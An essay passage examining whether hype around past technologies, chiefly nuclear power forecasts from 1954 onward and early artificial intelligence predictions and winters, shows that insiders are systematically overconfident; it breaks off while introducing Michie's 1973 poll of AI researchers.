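# Hype cycles in past technologies as evidence on insider overconfidence

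## The question and the terms needed to test it

People who develop a new technology often predict that it will define an era. Physicists and engineers said this about nuclear power in the 1950s, computer scientists said it about artificial intelligence soon afterwards, and enthusiasts later said it about cold fusion, nanotechnology and cryptocurrency. Most of those forecasts failed, at least by the dates their makers gave, and people now often cite the failures as a reason to doubt similar forecasts. The strength of that argument depends on how the forecasts failed and who made them.

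Nuclear power provides the clearest numerical example. In 1975 Goodman and Krymm projected about 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear capacity worldwide by 2000. They wrote their article, *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes and inspects civil nuclear power. The IAEA (2001) counted 351 gigawatts at the end of 2000, roughly a tenth of the projection. Goodman and Krymm spent much of the article on the difficulty of forecasting, and conceded that earlier nuclear forecasts had varied with the forecasters' optimism. Yet they wrote of "the certainty that nuclear power will play a decisive role" in the world's energy supply, and thought it reasonable to expect reactors to generate more than half of the world's electricity by the turn of the century.

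From cases like this one people build an argument with three premises:

1. In past booms, insiders said that their technology would define an era.
2. Most of them were wrong.
3. Insiders now say the same of some new technology.

The conclusion is that the new claim deserves a discount, meaning less belief than its backers' confidence and expertise would otherwise justify. Calculating the size of the discount requires probabilities, and the result can be no better than the premises used.

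The philosopher William MacAskill has made a wider version of the argument, about moments in history. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he argued that anyone who concludes that they live at the most influential time ever should first suspect their own reasoning, because people have a poor record of judging the importance of events. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) develops the same case at more length. He attributes the error to salience, because current events are easier to see than those in the distant past or the future, and to confirmation bias, because people who want action on some danger tend to collect arguments for it. Both could plausibly affect an engineer who works on one technology every day.

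The track record he offers is too thin for the argument, though. The examples in the 2019 essay are technologies whose dangers people exaggerated, such as the train, the bicycle and genetically modified organisms, but a public scare about bicycles doesn't show what bicycle makers expected. The later chapter adds Li Si, a statesman of ancient China, who urged the ruler of Qin to crush the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si was promoting a policy, and he was also more or less right, since Qin unified China and the imperial system lasted about two thousand years.

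### Where the argument could go wrong

A forecast can be wrong for several reasons. The forecaster may be too optimistic, or more certain than the evidence justifies. He may also be selling something. A founder who privately gives his product a one-in-five chance of success, but tells investors that it cannot fail, has misled them without misjudging its chances. Or the forecaster may be unlucky. Someone who correctly gives each of ten events a 70% chance should expect about three of them not to happen. These causes call for different responses. Salesmanship is a reason to discount public forecasts but not answers to a confidential survey, and bad luck is not a reason to discount either.

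People remember cold fusion as a case of hype because it flopped. To estimate how often such claims fail, we need to study not only the flops but also the technologies that insiders rated correctly or underrated.

The best-remembered insiders may also be unrepresentative. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. Prominent heads of AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average expert on the panel gave a 23% chance that the world of 2030 would most resemble the "rapid" scenario, the one closest to some of those predictions, and a 28% chance that progress would level off near where it stood. Whichever side proves more accurate, a historian who relied only on interviews with the company heads would badly misjudge the field's opinion.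 Histories of older booms probably run the same risk routinely, because bold statements are printed and preserved.

### Terms

An insider is someone who researches, builds, funds or sells the technology. These roles bring different knowledge and incentives. A reactor physicist knows whether a design will sustain a chain reaction, while the firm that sells the reactor knows what the last one cost and may have reason not to disclose it. So it matters which kind of insider made each forecast. Goodman and Krymm, for example, studied nuclear power, but they wrote for an agency with a mission to promote it.

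Optimism bias is a tendency to forecast earlier, cheaper or larger success than occurs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* contains an example. In 2022 the institute, which also runs LEAP, asked specialists what hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost in 2024. Their median forecast was $3.50 a kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. This single miss proves little, because establishing a tendency requires repeated misses in the same direction.

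Overconfidence means holding beliefs with more certainty than one's accuracy warrants, and it can be optimistic or pessimistic. An optimistic example is the US Atomic Energy Commission's forecast of world nuclear capacity in 2000, reprinted by Goodman and Krymm. It ranged from 2,450 to 3,950 gigawatts, and even the lower end was seven times too high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a pessimistic example, an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters (people who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments) predicted how well AI systems would score on standard tests. They gave very little probability to scores as high as the ones the systems achieved.

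Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about three times in ten. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and improving it seems to require feedback. In Steinhardt's experiment, for example, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, although the superforecasters continued to underestimate. An insider may announce a new era only once in a career and wait thirty years for the result, which leaves little chance to learn.

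Taking the outside view means judging a case by how similar past cases turned out, not by its own details. The reference class is the set of past cases chosen for comparison. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) shows how much can depend on that choice. In August and September 2025, the panel's organisers asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems selected by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. The experts' estimate was 10% by 2027 and 60% by 2040. Many of those who gave low numbers took the outside view, pointing out that only one of the seven had been solved in 25 years. Those who gave high numbers mostly ignored that base rate and pointed to how fast AI was improving at mathematics, in effect using a different reference class.

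The second group had the better one. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, in September 2026 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Some of the low numbers also reflected the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and award, so not all of the gap was a misjudgement of AI. Past cases are still worth consulting, but somebody has to choose them, and here that choice largely determined the estimates.

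### The hype cycle

The best-known model of inflated expectations is the hype cycle, a curve of expectations over time that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology advisory firm Gartner, introduced in 1995. Gartner divides it into five phases. At the Innovation Trigger, a breakthrough attracts publicity, often before any usable product exists. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, publicity exceeds what has been proven, with some successes and many failures. In the Trough of Disillusionment, trials disappoint, interest wanes and some producers go out of business. On the Slope of Enlightenment, the survivors release second- and third-generation products, and buyers learn what the technology is good for. At the Plateau of Productivity, adoption becomes mainstream. According to Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Software Engineering, 2025* (2025), moving through the cycle often takes three to five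 years, and some innovations never complete it.

If the model were right, it would weaken the argument for a discount, because a crash in expectations would be a normal stage for technologies that later succeed. Gartner's favourite example is online business. CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology* reproduces the firm's claim that its 1999 e-business curve correctly anticipated the dot-com bust of 2001 and the later return of e-business as "business as usual". This is one success, chosen by the firm that sells the model, and people who have checked the curve against many technologies have found that few follow it.

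The curve is also the wrong measure for judging insiders. Its vertical axis represents market expectations (Gartner labelled it "visibility" until 2009), so a peak may mostly reflect excitement among journalists and investors while researchers stay calm.

### Four ways for a forecast to fail

A forecaster can be wrong about whether a technology works, when it arrives, what it costs and how widely it spreads, or how much it matters in history. These errors are fairly independent, except that if a technology does not work at all, as critics concluded of cold fusion, there is no cost or adoption to forecast.

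The 1975 nuclear forecast shows how the scores can differ. Reactors worked, but by 2000, the predicted date, they had spread to only about a tenth of the predicted capacity. A forecast of that form doesn't let us cleanly separate the timing error from the spread error, because in 2000 we couldn't tell whether the remaining capacity would come late or never. The score for importance depends on the country. The IAEA put nuclear power's share of the world's electricity in 2000 at about 16%, which is hard to call decisive, but in France the share was 76.4%.

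A forecast can also miss its date by decades and still be right about what would happen. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had built some of the first artificial-intelligence programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. No computer had done so by 1968, and for a long time people cited the prediction as a standard example of hype. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof runs to 17 million lines in a language that computers can check, and Williams reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Simon and Newell were right that computers would come to do important mathematics,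 but their date was wrong by more than half a century, or somewhat less if one counts lesser machine proofs in between. Recording the forecast only as "failed" would hide that distinction, so each historical case needs a score on all four counts.

Historical importance is the hardest of the four to score because it has no natural unit. The statistician Nate Silver has proposed one scale, the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 (of the century), and agriculture is at level 9 (of the millennium). Level 10 is for events comparable to the rise of humans. The levels are rough and disputable, but they allow different groups to answer the same question.

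### What would show a bias of insiders

Showing that insiders are biased requires a known outcome and a comparison with outsiders who answered the same question at the same time. Even if every insider forecast in a boom turned out too hopeful, that would not show that closeness to the technology was to blame, because outsiders may have been just as hopeful. Without a known outcome, a gap between the groups is only a disagreement, and the insiders may know better.

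The Forecasting Research Institute ran a comparison of this kind in 2022, a tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made forecasts on 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. The experts did worse on clean energy. Both groups' median forecasts for the cost of renewable hydrogen were below the actual $7.50 a kilogram, but the superforecasters' $4.50 was closer. The experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts did better on AI. Across four measures of progress, they had given an average probability of 24.6% to what then happened, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%.

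In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the outsiders did. This made their forecasts less accurate in one field and more accurate in the other, and the two groups were almost equally accurate overall on questions within the experts' own fields. Being more optimistic than outsiders is therefore a bias only if it leads to error across many technologies, and a tournament covering a handful of technologies cannot establish whether it does. "Domain expert" is also a broader category than "insider", since it can include people who study a technology's risks and have nothing to sell.

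Even a consistent gap would not show its cause. People who think a technology will change the world are more likely to go and work on it, so a field may be full of believers even if working in it changes nobody's mind. Separating this selection effect from the effect of working in the field would require following the same people from before they entered it, rather than comparing people at a single date.

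Forecasts of AI's historical importance can be compared across groups, but they can't be checked yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports where on Silver's scale three groups expect AI to stand by 2040. The experts' average was 8.06, the superforecasters' 7.89 and the public's 7.25. Nine months earlier, the experts had averaged 7.86 and the superforecasters 7.50, so both averages rose and the gap between them narrowed. The experts may have been right early, or enthusiasm may have spread. Nobody can score these answers before 2040, and accuracy on shorter questions is a poor substitute, because in the 2022 tournament people's accuracy on near-term questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about risks over the century. Testing claims about a whole era today therefore requires old forecasts, about technologies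 whose era has had time to arrive.

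## Nuclear power: forecasts from 1954 to 2000

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told an audience of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter", a line critics of nuclear power have quoted ever since. The AEC then ran both the American weapons programme and the development of civilian reactors, so Strauss was an insider who funded the technology.

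Strauss almost certainly meant fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that powers nuclear stations. Defenders of the industry sometimes say he meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, as a trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, argued in 1980. According to this argument, he did not name the power source because the AEC's fusion programme was still secret. Thomas Wellock, historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, examined the argument in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* and found no support for it in Strauss's papers. The staff's suggestions for the speech concerned the civilian reactor programme, and the speech itself dealt with fission. When radio interviewers asked Strauss a few days later about the phrase and about commercial power from reactors, he repeated the forecast and said the day might be "close at hand". In 1955,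 when he disclosed the fusion programme, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

He told the science writers that a serious government body shouldn't make predictions, but that he would venture a few as a private person. The electricity companies, which would have to buy the reactors and sell the power, disliked what he said. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the phrase "a myth", because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill that even very cheap fuel would not make electricity nearly free. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion". According to Wellock, economic evaluations inside the AEC were also less optimistic than its chairman's predictions. The journalist William Laurence of the *New York Times* was one of those who did take up the phrase. He expected that within a decade only hydroelectric power could compete with nuclear fuel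 on price.

The most famous forecast in the history of nuclear power was one official's opinion, and many people closest to the business rejected it, so it is poor evidence of what insiders in general believed. The numerical forecasts of the next two decades are better evidence because forecasters made them repeatedly and for dates that have now passed.

### Forecasts for 1980

Goodman and Krymm collected twelve years of forecasts of US nuclear capacity in 1980. The last column of the table divides each forecast by 49.7 gigawatts, the capacity of the 68 American reactors that Krymm and Charpentier's *Nuclear Power Development* lists for the beginning of 1979. A capacity figure from the end of 1980 would be slightly higher and the ratios slightly lower.

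| Year of forecast | US capacity forecast for 1980 (gigawatts) | Ratio to actual capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 1964 | 75 | 1.5 |
| 1966 | 95 | 1.9 |
| 1967 | 145 | 2.9 |
| 1970 | 150 | 3.0 |
| 1971 | 151 | 3.0 |
| 1972 | 132 | 2.7 |
| 1974 | 102 | 2.1 |

The earliest forecast was the most accurate, and it was too low. Forecasts became inflated later, as reactors became a commercial success, which fits poorly with the view that insiders start with inflated hopes that experience then corrects. Utilities around the world had ordered only 27 power reactors by the end of 1964, then ordered 14 in 1965, 23 in 1966 and 33 in 1967. Over those three years, the American forecast for 1980 nearly doubled. Forecasters seem to have assumed that the boom in sales would continue.

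World reactor orders kept rising after 1971, reaching 52 in 1974, while American forecasts for 1980 fell by a third. The forecasts probably fell because 1980 was by then close enough for delays at individual plants to affect them.

Even so, the 1974 forecast, made only six years ahead, was double the outcome. Construction delays may explain why. *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986), from the US Energy Information Administration, reports that utilities starting a plant in 1974 or 1975 expected construction to take 68 months, which would have meant finishing in about 1980. It took 132 months on average. Anyone who believed the schedules would have counted plants for 1980 that did not open until the mid-1980s.

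### Forecasts for 2000

The forecasts for the end of the century were much less accurate. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences puts American nuclear capacity in 2000 at 98 gigawatts. World capacity was 351 gigawatts.

| Forecast | Area | Gigawatts forecast for 2000 | Ratio to actual capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1974 | United States | 850 to 1,400 | 8.7 to 14.3 |
| AEC, 1974 | World | 2,450 to 3,950 | 7.0 to 11.3 |
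| IAEA, 1974, most likely | World | 3,600 | 10.3 |
| IAEA, 1974, maximum | World | 5,300 | 15.1 |
| Krymm and Charpentier, 1980 | World | 1,030 to 1,650 | 2.9 to 4.7 |

Goodman and Krymm used the figure of 5,300 to estimate how much uranium the world might need if every obstacle to nuclear power disappeared within ten years, not to predict what would happen. They wrote that caution required a probable minimum and a maximum, then gave a reference case of 3,600 and a hypothetical maximum of 5,300. Because their range extended only upwards from the reference case, it didn't show readers how badly they thought things might go.

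The IAEA forecast slower growth than nuclear power had just had. World nuclear capacity had risen from 7.1 gigawatts in 1965 to about 92 in 1975, or roughly 29% a year. Reaching 3,600 gigawatts by 2000 required only about 16% a year. Actual growth was about 5.5%. Someone taking the outside view in 1975, with nuclear power's first two decades as the reference class, could easily have defended the IAEA's number.

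The 1980 forecast was much lower than the earlier ones, and the forecasters described it as modest by comparison. It was still too high by a factor of roughly three or more. The top of its range for 1985 was 353 gigawatts, about the world's actual capacity in 2000.

### Demand and cost

Before the oil crisis of 1973 and 1974, Goodman and Krymm recalled, planners firmly believed that electricity consumption in industrial countries would keep growing by 7 to 8% a year for the rest of the century. At 7%, consumption doubles about every ten years. Goodman and Krymm thought the crisis had made such forecasts hazardous, but their own forecast implied a similar growth rate for the world's generating capacity. They expected 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear capacity to be close to 40% of the world total in 2000, which implies a total of about 9,000. The total in 1978 was 1,830 gigawatts, so reaching 9,000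 by 2000 would have required growth of about 7.5% a year.

Goodman and Krymm expected reactors to supply more than half of the world's electricity, at least three times the actual 16%. This accounts for a factor of at least three in their tenfold error. Most of the remaining factor of three or so came from overestimating the world's total electricity use, which had little to do with reactors.

Other energy forecasters also overestimated demand. The American Academy reproduces several models from the early 1970s that all predicted far more American energy use in 2000 than occurred. The forecasters had extrapolated from years of cheap oil and did not foresee how much energy people would save once prices rose. One forecast came close, by Amory Lovins, an advocate of renewable energy, who built it to show that a future powered by renewables was possible, not to extend the trends of the time.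 The Academy also warns that people sometimes use projections of fast-growing demand to argue for new power plants, so the overestimates may not always have been honest mistakes. Still, a mistake shared across a whole profession is weak evidence that closeness to nuclear technology caused it.

The assumption about cost was more specific to nuclear power. After the price of oil quadrupled, Goodman and Krymm calculated that nuclear fuel would cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1.6 cents for fuel oil. They wrote that the saving, about $70 a year per kilowatt of capacity, would pay back the largest expected difference in construction cost between a nuclear and an oil-fired station within three or four years. By their reasoning, nearly all large new stations from 1980 onwards should have been nuclear on economic grounds alone.

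The forecasters knew that economics was not the only constraint and discussed finance, licensing and public opinion at some length. Only the 5,300-gigawatt case treated cost as the sole criterion. Their forecasts were weakest on cost. Three or four years of savings came to $210 to $280 a kilowatt. American plants begun in 1974 and 1975 exceeded their estimates by about $1,700 a kilowatt in 1982 prices, or roughly $900 in 1974 prices. Oil-fired stations also became more expensive, so the comparison is crude, but the nuclear overrun alone was more than three times the largest gap the forecasters had allowed for.

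### What the plants cost

The Energy Information Administration compared estimates with outcomes for 75 American reactors. It used overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost at 1982 prices if its owner could build it all at once. This excludes inflation and interest, so an overrun in the table means the builders used more labour, materials, equipment or land than planned.

| Construction began | Reactors | Estimate at start ($ per kilowatt) | Actual ($ per kilowatt) | Overrun | Planned months | Actual months |
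|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 623 | 109% | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 1,062 | 194% | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,407 | 248% | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,891 | 218% | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,346 | 281% | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 2,132 | 169% | 74 | 112 |

The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) converted these data to 2006 dollars and calculated an average overrun of 207%, which means the average reactor cost about three times its estimate. The sample probably understates the overruns, because it leaves out plants that were due to open after 1986 and because eight of the reactors in the last two rows were still only about 90% complete.

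The margin for higher construction costs was far too small to absorb this. Multinational Monitor (1986) reported that, on most analysts' assumptions, a nuclear plant could cost 20 to 40% more to build than a coal plant and still produce electricity at the same lifetime cost.

Utilities raised their estimates over the decade. In 1974 and 1975 they expected a new plant to cost $615 a kilowatt, almost exactly what the plants begun in 1966 and 1967 had turned out to cost. They seem to have learned from the finished plants but missed the trend. The full cost of a plant, including finance, was rising by about 14% a year after inflation, so the cost of the most recently completed reactor was a poor guide to what a new one would cost.

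Reactor owners also kept underestimating costs late in construction. Reactors begun in 1970 and 1971 ended up costing $1,407 a kilowatt, but when they were 90% complete their owners still expected $1,105. Optimism about an untried technology can hardly explain an error made so close to completion.

Multinational Monitor quotes I. C. Bupp, a professor at Harvard Business School, as describing in 1978 a "systematic confusion of expectation with fact, of hope with reality" over thirty years of nuclear development. Bupp attributed this to a lack of independent analysis of actual costs. If he was right, insiders' privileged knowledge of costs helped them less than one would expect, because many of the figures that circulated as cost data were forecasts.

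### Regulation and accidents

People in the industry reply that the engineers judged the technology correctly, and that regulators, protesters and the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 then made it expensive. Krymm and Charpentier gave an early version of this argument. They said the drop in reactor orders from 52 in 1974 to 9 in 1978 "can not be explained in economic terms" and blamed "human and political factors".

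The Three Mile Island accident cannot have caused that fall, which came before it, or most of the early cost overruns. Reactors begun in 1968 and 1969 took 107 months to build on average, so a typical one was finished in 1977 or 1978, before the accident, at nearly three times its estimated cost. The accident matters more for the plants that were still under construction afterwards. The Congressional Budget Office counted more than 40 of these, with cost overruns above 250%.

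Regulation is a more plausible explanation. The Energy Information Administration found that, with other factors held constant, overnight costs rose by about 9% for each year later that construction began. It attributed this rise to stricter rules at the start of construction, partly offset by whatever the industry had learned. Rules also changed during construction, which forced builders to redo finished work, and slower projects faced more of these changes. Utilities could not have foreseen some of the regulatory changes when they made their first estimates.

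But the agency's statisticians reported that they could not separate the effects of regulation from those of poor management. One of their results points towards management. Utilities that ran their own construction built plants for about 35% less than those that hired outside managers, and only the first group's costs fell with experience, though both groups worked under the same federal rules. More capable utilities may have been more likely to manage their own projects, so the arrangement may not account for the whole 35%. The initial wait for a construction permit doesn't explain much either. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* cites the AEC's statement that by 1974 it was issuing these permits within 19 months of an application, whereas the plants begun that year and the next fell more than five years behind schedule after work started.

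Some of the increase was part of a general rise in the cost of building power plants of every kind, which the AEC observed in 1974. The NRRI, a research institute serving American utility regulators, put the rise in nuclear plant costs at nearly 18% a year over the previous decade and noted that new coal plants had also become more expensive (NRRI, 1980).

The best support for the industry's reply comes from experience abroad, which indicates that the American overruns were not inherent in the technology. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* presents a study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much more slowly in many places than in the United States, and in some periods they fell. The institute favours nuclear power, but the Congressional Budget Office, which has no such commitment,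 also reports that a Japanese utility built two reactors of a new design in the 1990s for close to the manufacturers' estimates. However, a Finnish project was €700 million over budget by 2007.

That clears the engineers of misjudging reactors, but it is a much weaker defense of the people who forecast capacity, because the number of reactors the world builds depends partly on what regulators, voters and construction managers do. Goodman and Krymm had listed licensing and public attitudes among the constraints that nobody could yet quantify. They should therefore have given a wider range with a much lower bottom end, and because they did not, their mistake was overconfidence at least as much as optimism.

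### Electricity and weapons

All of these forecasts concern electricity, but "the atomic age" also included weapons. In 1945, twelve years after the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs. Nuclear weapons have been central to relations between the great powers ever since.

Lederer (2026), in *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says*, reported a speech to the United Nations by Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA. Grossi predicted a great expansion of nuclear power, but he also spoke about North Korea's growing weapons programme, which his inspectors cannot see, and about Iran, whose nuclear sites the United States bombed in 2025. He also mentioned worrying reports that other countries, which he did not name, were talking about acquiring nuclear weapons.

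An observer in 1950 who said atomic energy would define an era would have a strong case today about war and diplomacy, but not about household electricity, except in France and perhaps a few other countries. The weapons needed only a handful of governments willing to spend almost any amount, while reactors had to compete with coal and gas for decades. Strauss offered his predictions as a "forecast for an age of peace", with an end to great famines and much longer lives, so they concerned the civilian side of atomic energy, which disappointed.

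Anyone who counts nuclear power as a failed claim of historical importance has to specify which claim failed. The importance of nuclear weapons is hard to measure because their largest effect may have been to prevent wars, and nobody can count wars that did not happen.

### Forecasts since 2000

By 2000, insiders' forecasts were no longer too high. That year the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that covers all forms of energy and is separate from the IAEA, projected 323 gigawatts of nuclear capacity for 2020. By its count, actual capacity was 415 gigawatts, so the projection was 22% too low. Also in 2000, the Uranium Institute, the industry body that became the World Nuclear Association, projected 395 gigawatts for 2020. Actual capacity was 398 gigawatts by the association's slightly different count.

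Both results come from the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*, and the association has every reason to publicise them. Its count for 2020 also includes Japanese reactors that had stood idle since the 2011 Fukushima accident, which nobody in 2000 had predicted. A single comparison, chosen by the side whose forecast did better, is weak evidence. It does at least show that people who sell a technology can forecast it soberly, in this case after some twenty years of repeated disappointment.

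Optimism has since returned. Nuclear News' *IAEA* (2020) reported that the agency projected between 363 and 715 gigawatts for 2050, with the low case a slight decline in capacity. The following year the agency raised its projections for the first time since Fukushima, and it has raised them every year since. In September, Hunt (2026), in *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*, described the latest projections, which range from 641 to 1,045 gigawatts in 2050 and from 696 to 1,284 in 2060. Even the highest of these is little more than a third of what the agency once expected for 2000.

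Grossi attributes the expected growth to electrification, AI data centres and governments' worries about energy security. In both cases, more than a fifth of the new capacity would come from small modular reactors, which produce up to 300 megawatts each. The first few of these reactors are only now operating or under construction.

Capacity has not risen with the projections. At the end of 2025 the world had 413 operable reactors with a combined capacity of 377.1 gigawatts. The 2020 edition started from about 390 gigawatts, but the agency now lists nearly 20 gigawatts of idle reactors separately, so capacity has been roughly flat. Reactors generated a record amount of electricity in 2025, but total generation grew faster, and the nuclear share fell from 8.7% to 8.4%. Grossi gave the United Nations a figure of 10%. According to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report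 2026* (2026), construction began on eleven reactors in 2025, nine of them in China and two in Russia. Three reactors joined the grid that year and seven closed permanently.

The new projections improve on those of 1974 by including a low case, but even this case assumes that capacity will be added about two and a half times as fast as it has been recently. Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections* (2025) gives the recent average as about 5.9 gigawatts of new capacity a year. The low case, which the IAEA describes as a continuation of current trends, involves adding 521 gigawatts by 2060, or about 15 a year. The high case involves adding 1,017 gigawatts, or about 29 a year.

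## Artificial intelligence: the booms and winters from 1956 to 1993

Early forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) were wrong because the programs could not yet do what their builders expected, whereas forecasts about nuclear power were wrong mostly about cost and scale, after engineers had shown that reactors worked. AI became a named field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Its first boom was over by the mid-1970s, and a second collapsed in the late 1980s. Funding and interest fell sharply after each boom, and researchers call these periods AI winters.

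### Simon and Newell's four predictions

The most quoted forecasts of the first boom come from a banquet speech that Herbert Simon gave to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He and Allen Newell had prepared it together, and Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) is the printed version. They made four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
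2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most psychological theories would be computer programs, or statements in words about how such programs behave.

Both men built the technology they were describing. They and J. C. Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in logic by trial and error. It used rules of thumb, or heuristics, such as choosing a step that reduced the difference between its current position and the goal.

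Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the speech, including Simon's evidence. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another designed small electric motors, and a third played a fair game of checkers. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois had composed music that "a competent judge" told Simon was interesting. He warned that successful examples were "still very few". He based his predictions on these examples and on the speed of recent research, assuming that methods that worked on small problems would soon work on large ones.

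The mathematician Richard Bellman immediately objected that it was irresponsible to describe machines as thinking, learning and creating without defining the terms (quoted in Gigerenzer and Goldstein, *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*). In their reply, *Letter to the Editor* (1958), Simon and Newell summarised Bellman's view of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". They answered that by "thinking", "learning" and "creating" they meant exactly what people mean when they apply these words to humans.

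### How many researchers agreed

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, read several histories of AI and traced many of the famous forecasts to their original sources. Muehlhauser (2016) concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some, but not all, of the field's founders thought it might be only a couple of decades away.

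Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978. By 1970 he had moved his estimate back, and expected a machine far cleverer than any human in about 1994, give or take ten years.

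Other famous quotations are less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the Stanford robot Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely manage a straight corridor.

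Muehlhauser also defends Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as handling objects in rough surroundings, so Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. This defence is rather weak, because even if machines are better at every job, people can have a comparative advantage in the jobs where machines' lead is smallest.

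Some insiders were sceptical. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the Dartmouth workshop. At an event in 1961, he said that recognising patterns or translating languages efficiently might require a different type of computer from any that existed. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, debated Minsky and John McCarthy at the 1961 event. McCarthy told him that his picture of the field was almost completely false, and Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted".

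The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a longer attack in 1965, which Muehlhauser considers largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser guesses that the optimists might well have persuaded him if he had studied the field at the time for fewer than 15 hours, but that he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits that he wrote this knowing how things had turned out.

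Most early publications on AI gave no date for human-level machines. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write one down.

### The first winter

Machine translation lost its funding first. In 1966 an American advisory committee chaired by Pierce reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was likely to soon. The US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks, programs loosely modelled on connected brain cells, could not perform certain tasks. Funding for neural network research almost disappeared.

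In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the British government's research council. He judged that the field's discoveries had not had the impact its researchers had promised, and the government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. In the United States, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cut its AI spending around the same time, after Congress told it to focus on military missions.

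Historians disagree about how severe this winter was. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, called the decade from 1975 "boomtimes", because hopes of useful applications kept overall funding up. The dates of later winters are also uncertain. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) put sixteen published charts of AI's history on a common scale. The charts typically showed 1995 to 2010 as a winter, even though research on the Semantic Web, an attempt to make web pages usable by intelligent software, boomed after 2000. The charts may partly reflect which research their makers counted as AI.

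The critics of 1966 and 1973 judged the near future well, but the retreat from neural networks looks worse in retrospect, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Minsky and Papert had proved limits only for simple versions, and funders who applied those limits to the whole approach were overconfident in their pessimism. Shannon again judged better in 1963, when he called brain-like networks an important line of research with a long-range future but expected little spectacular from them for a decade or two.

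### Michie's poll

The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a poll that the British AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when machines would reach adult human intelligence. The counts in Stuart Armstrong's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* add up to 63, so a few people presumably did not answer.

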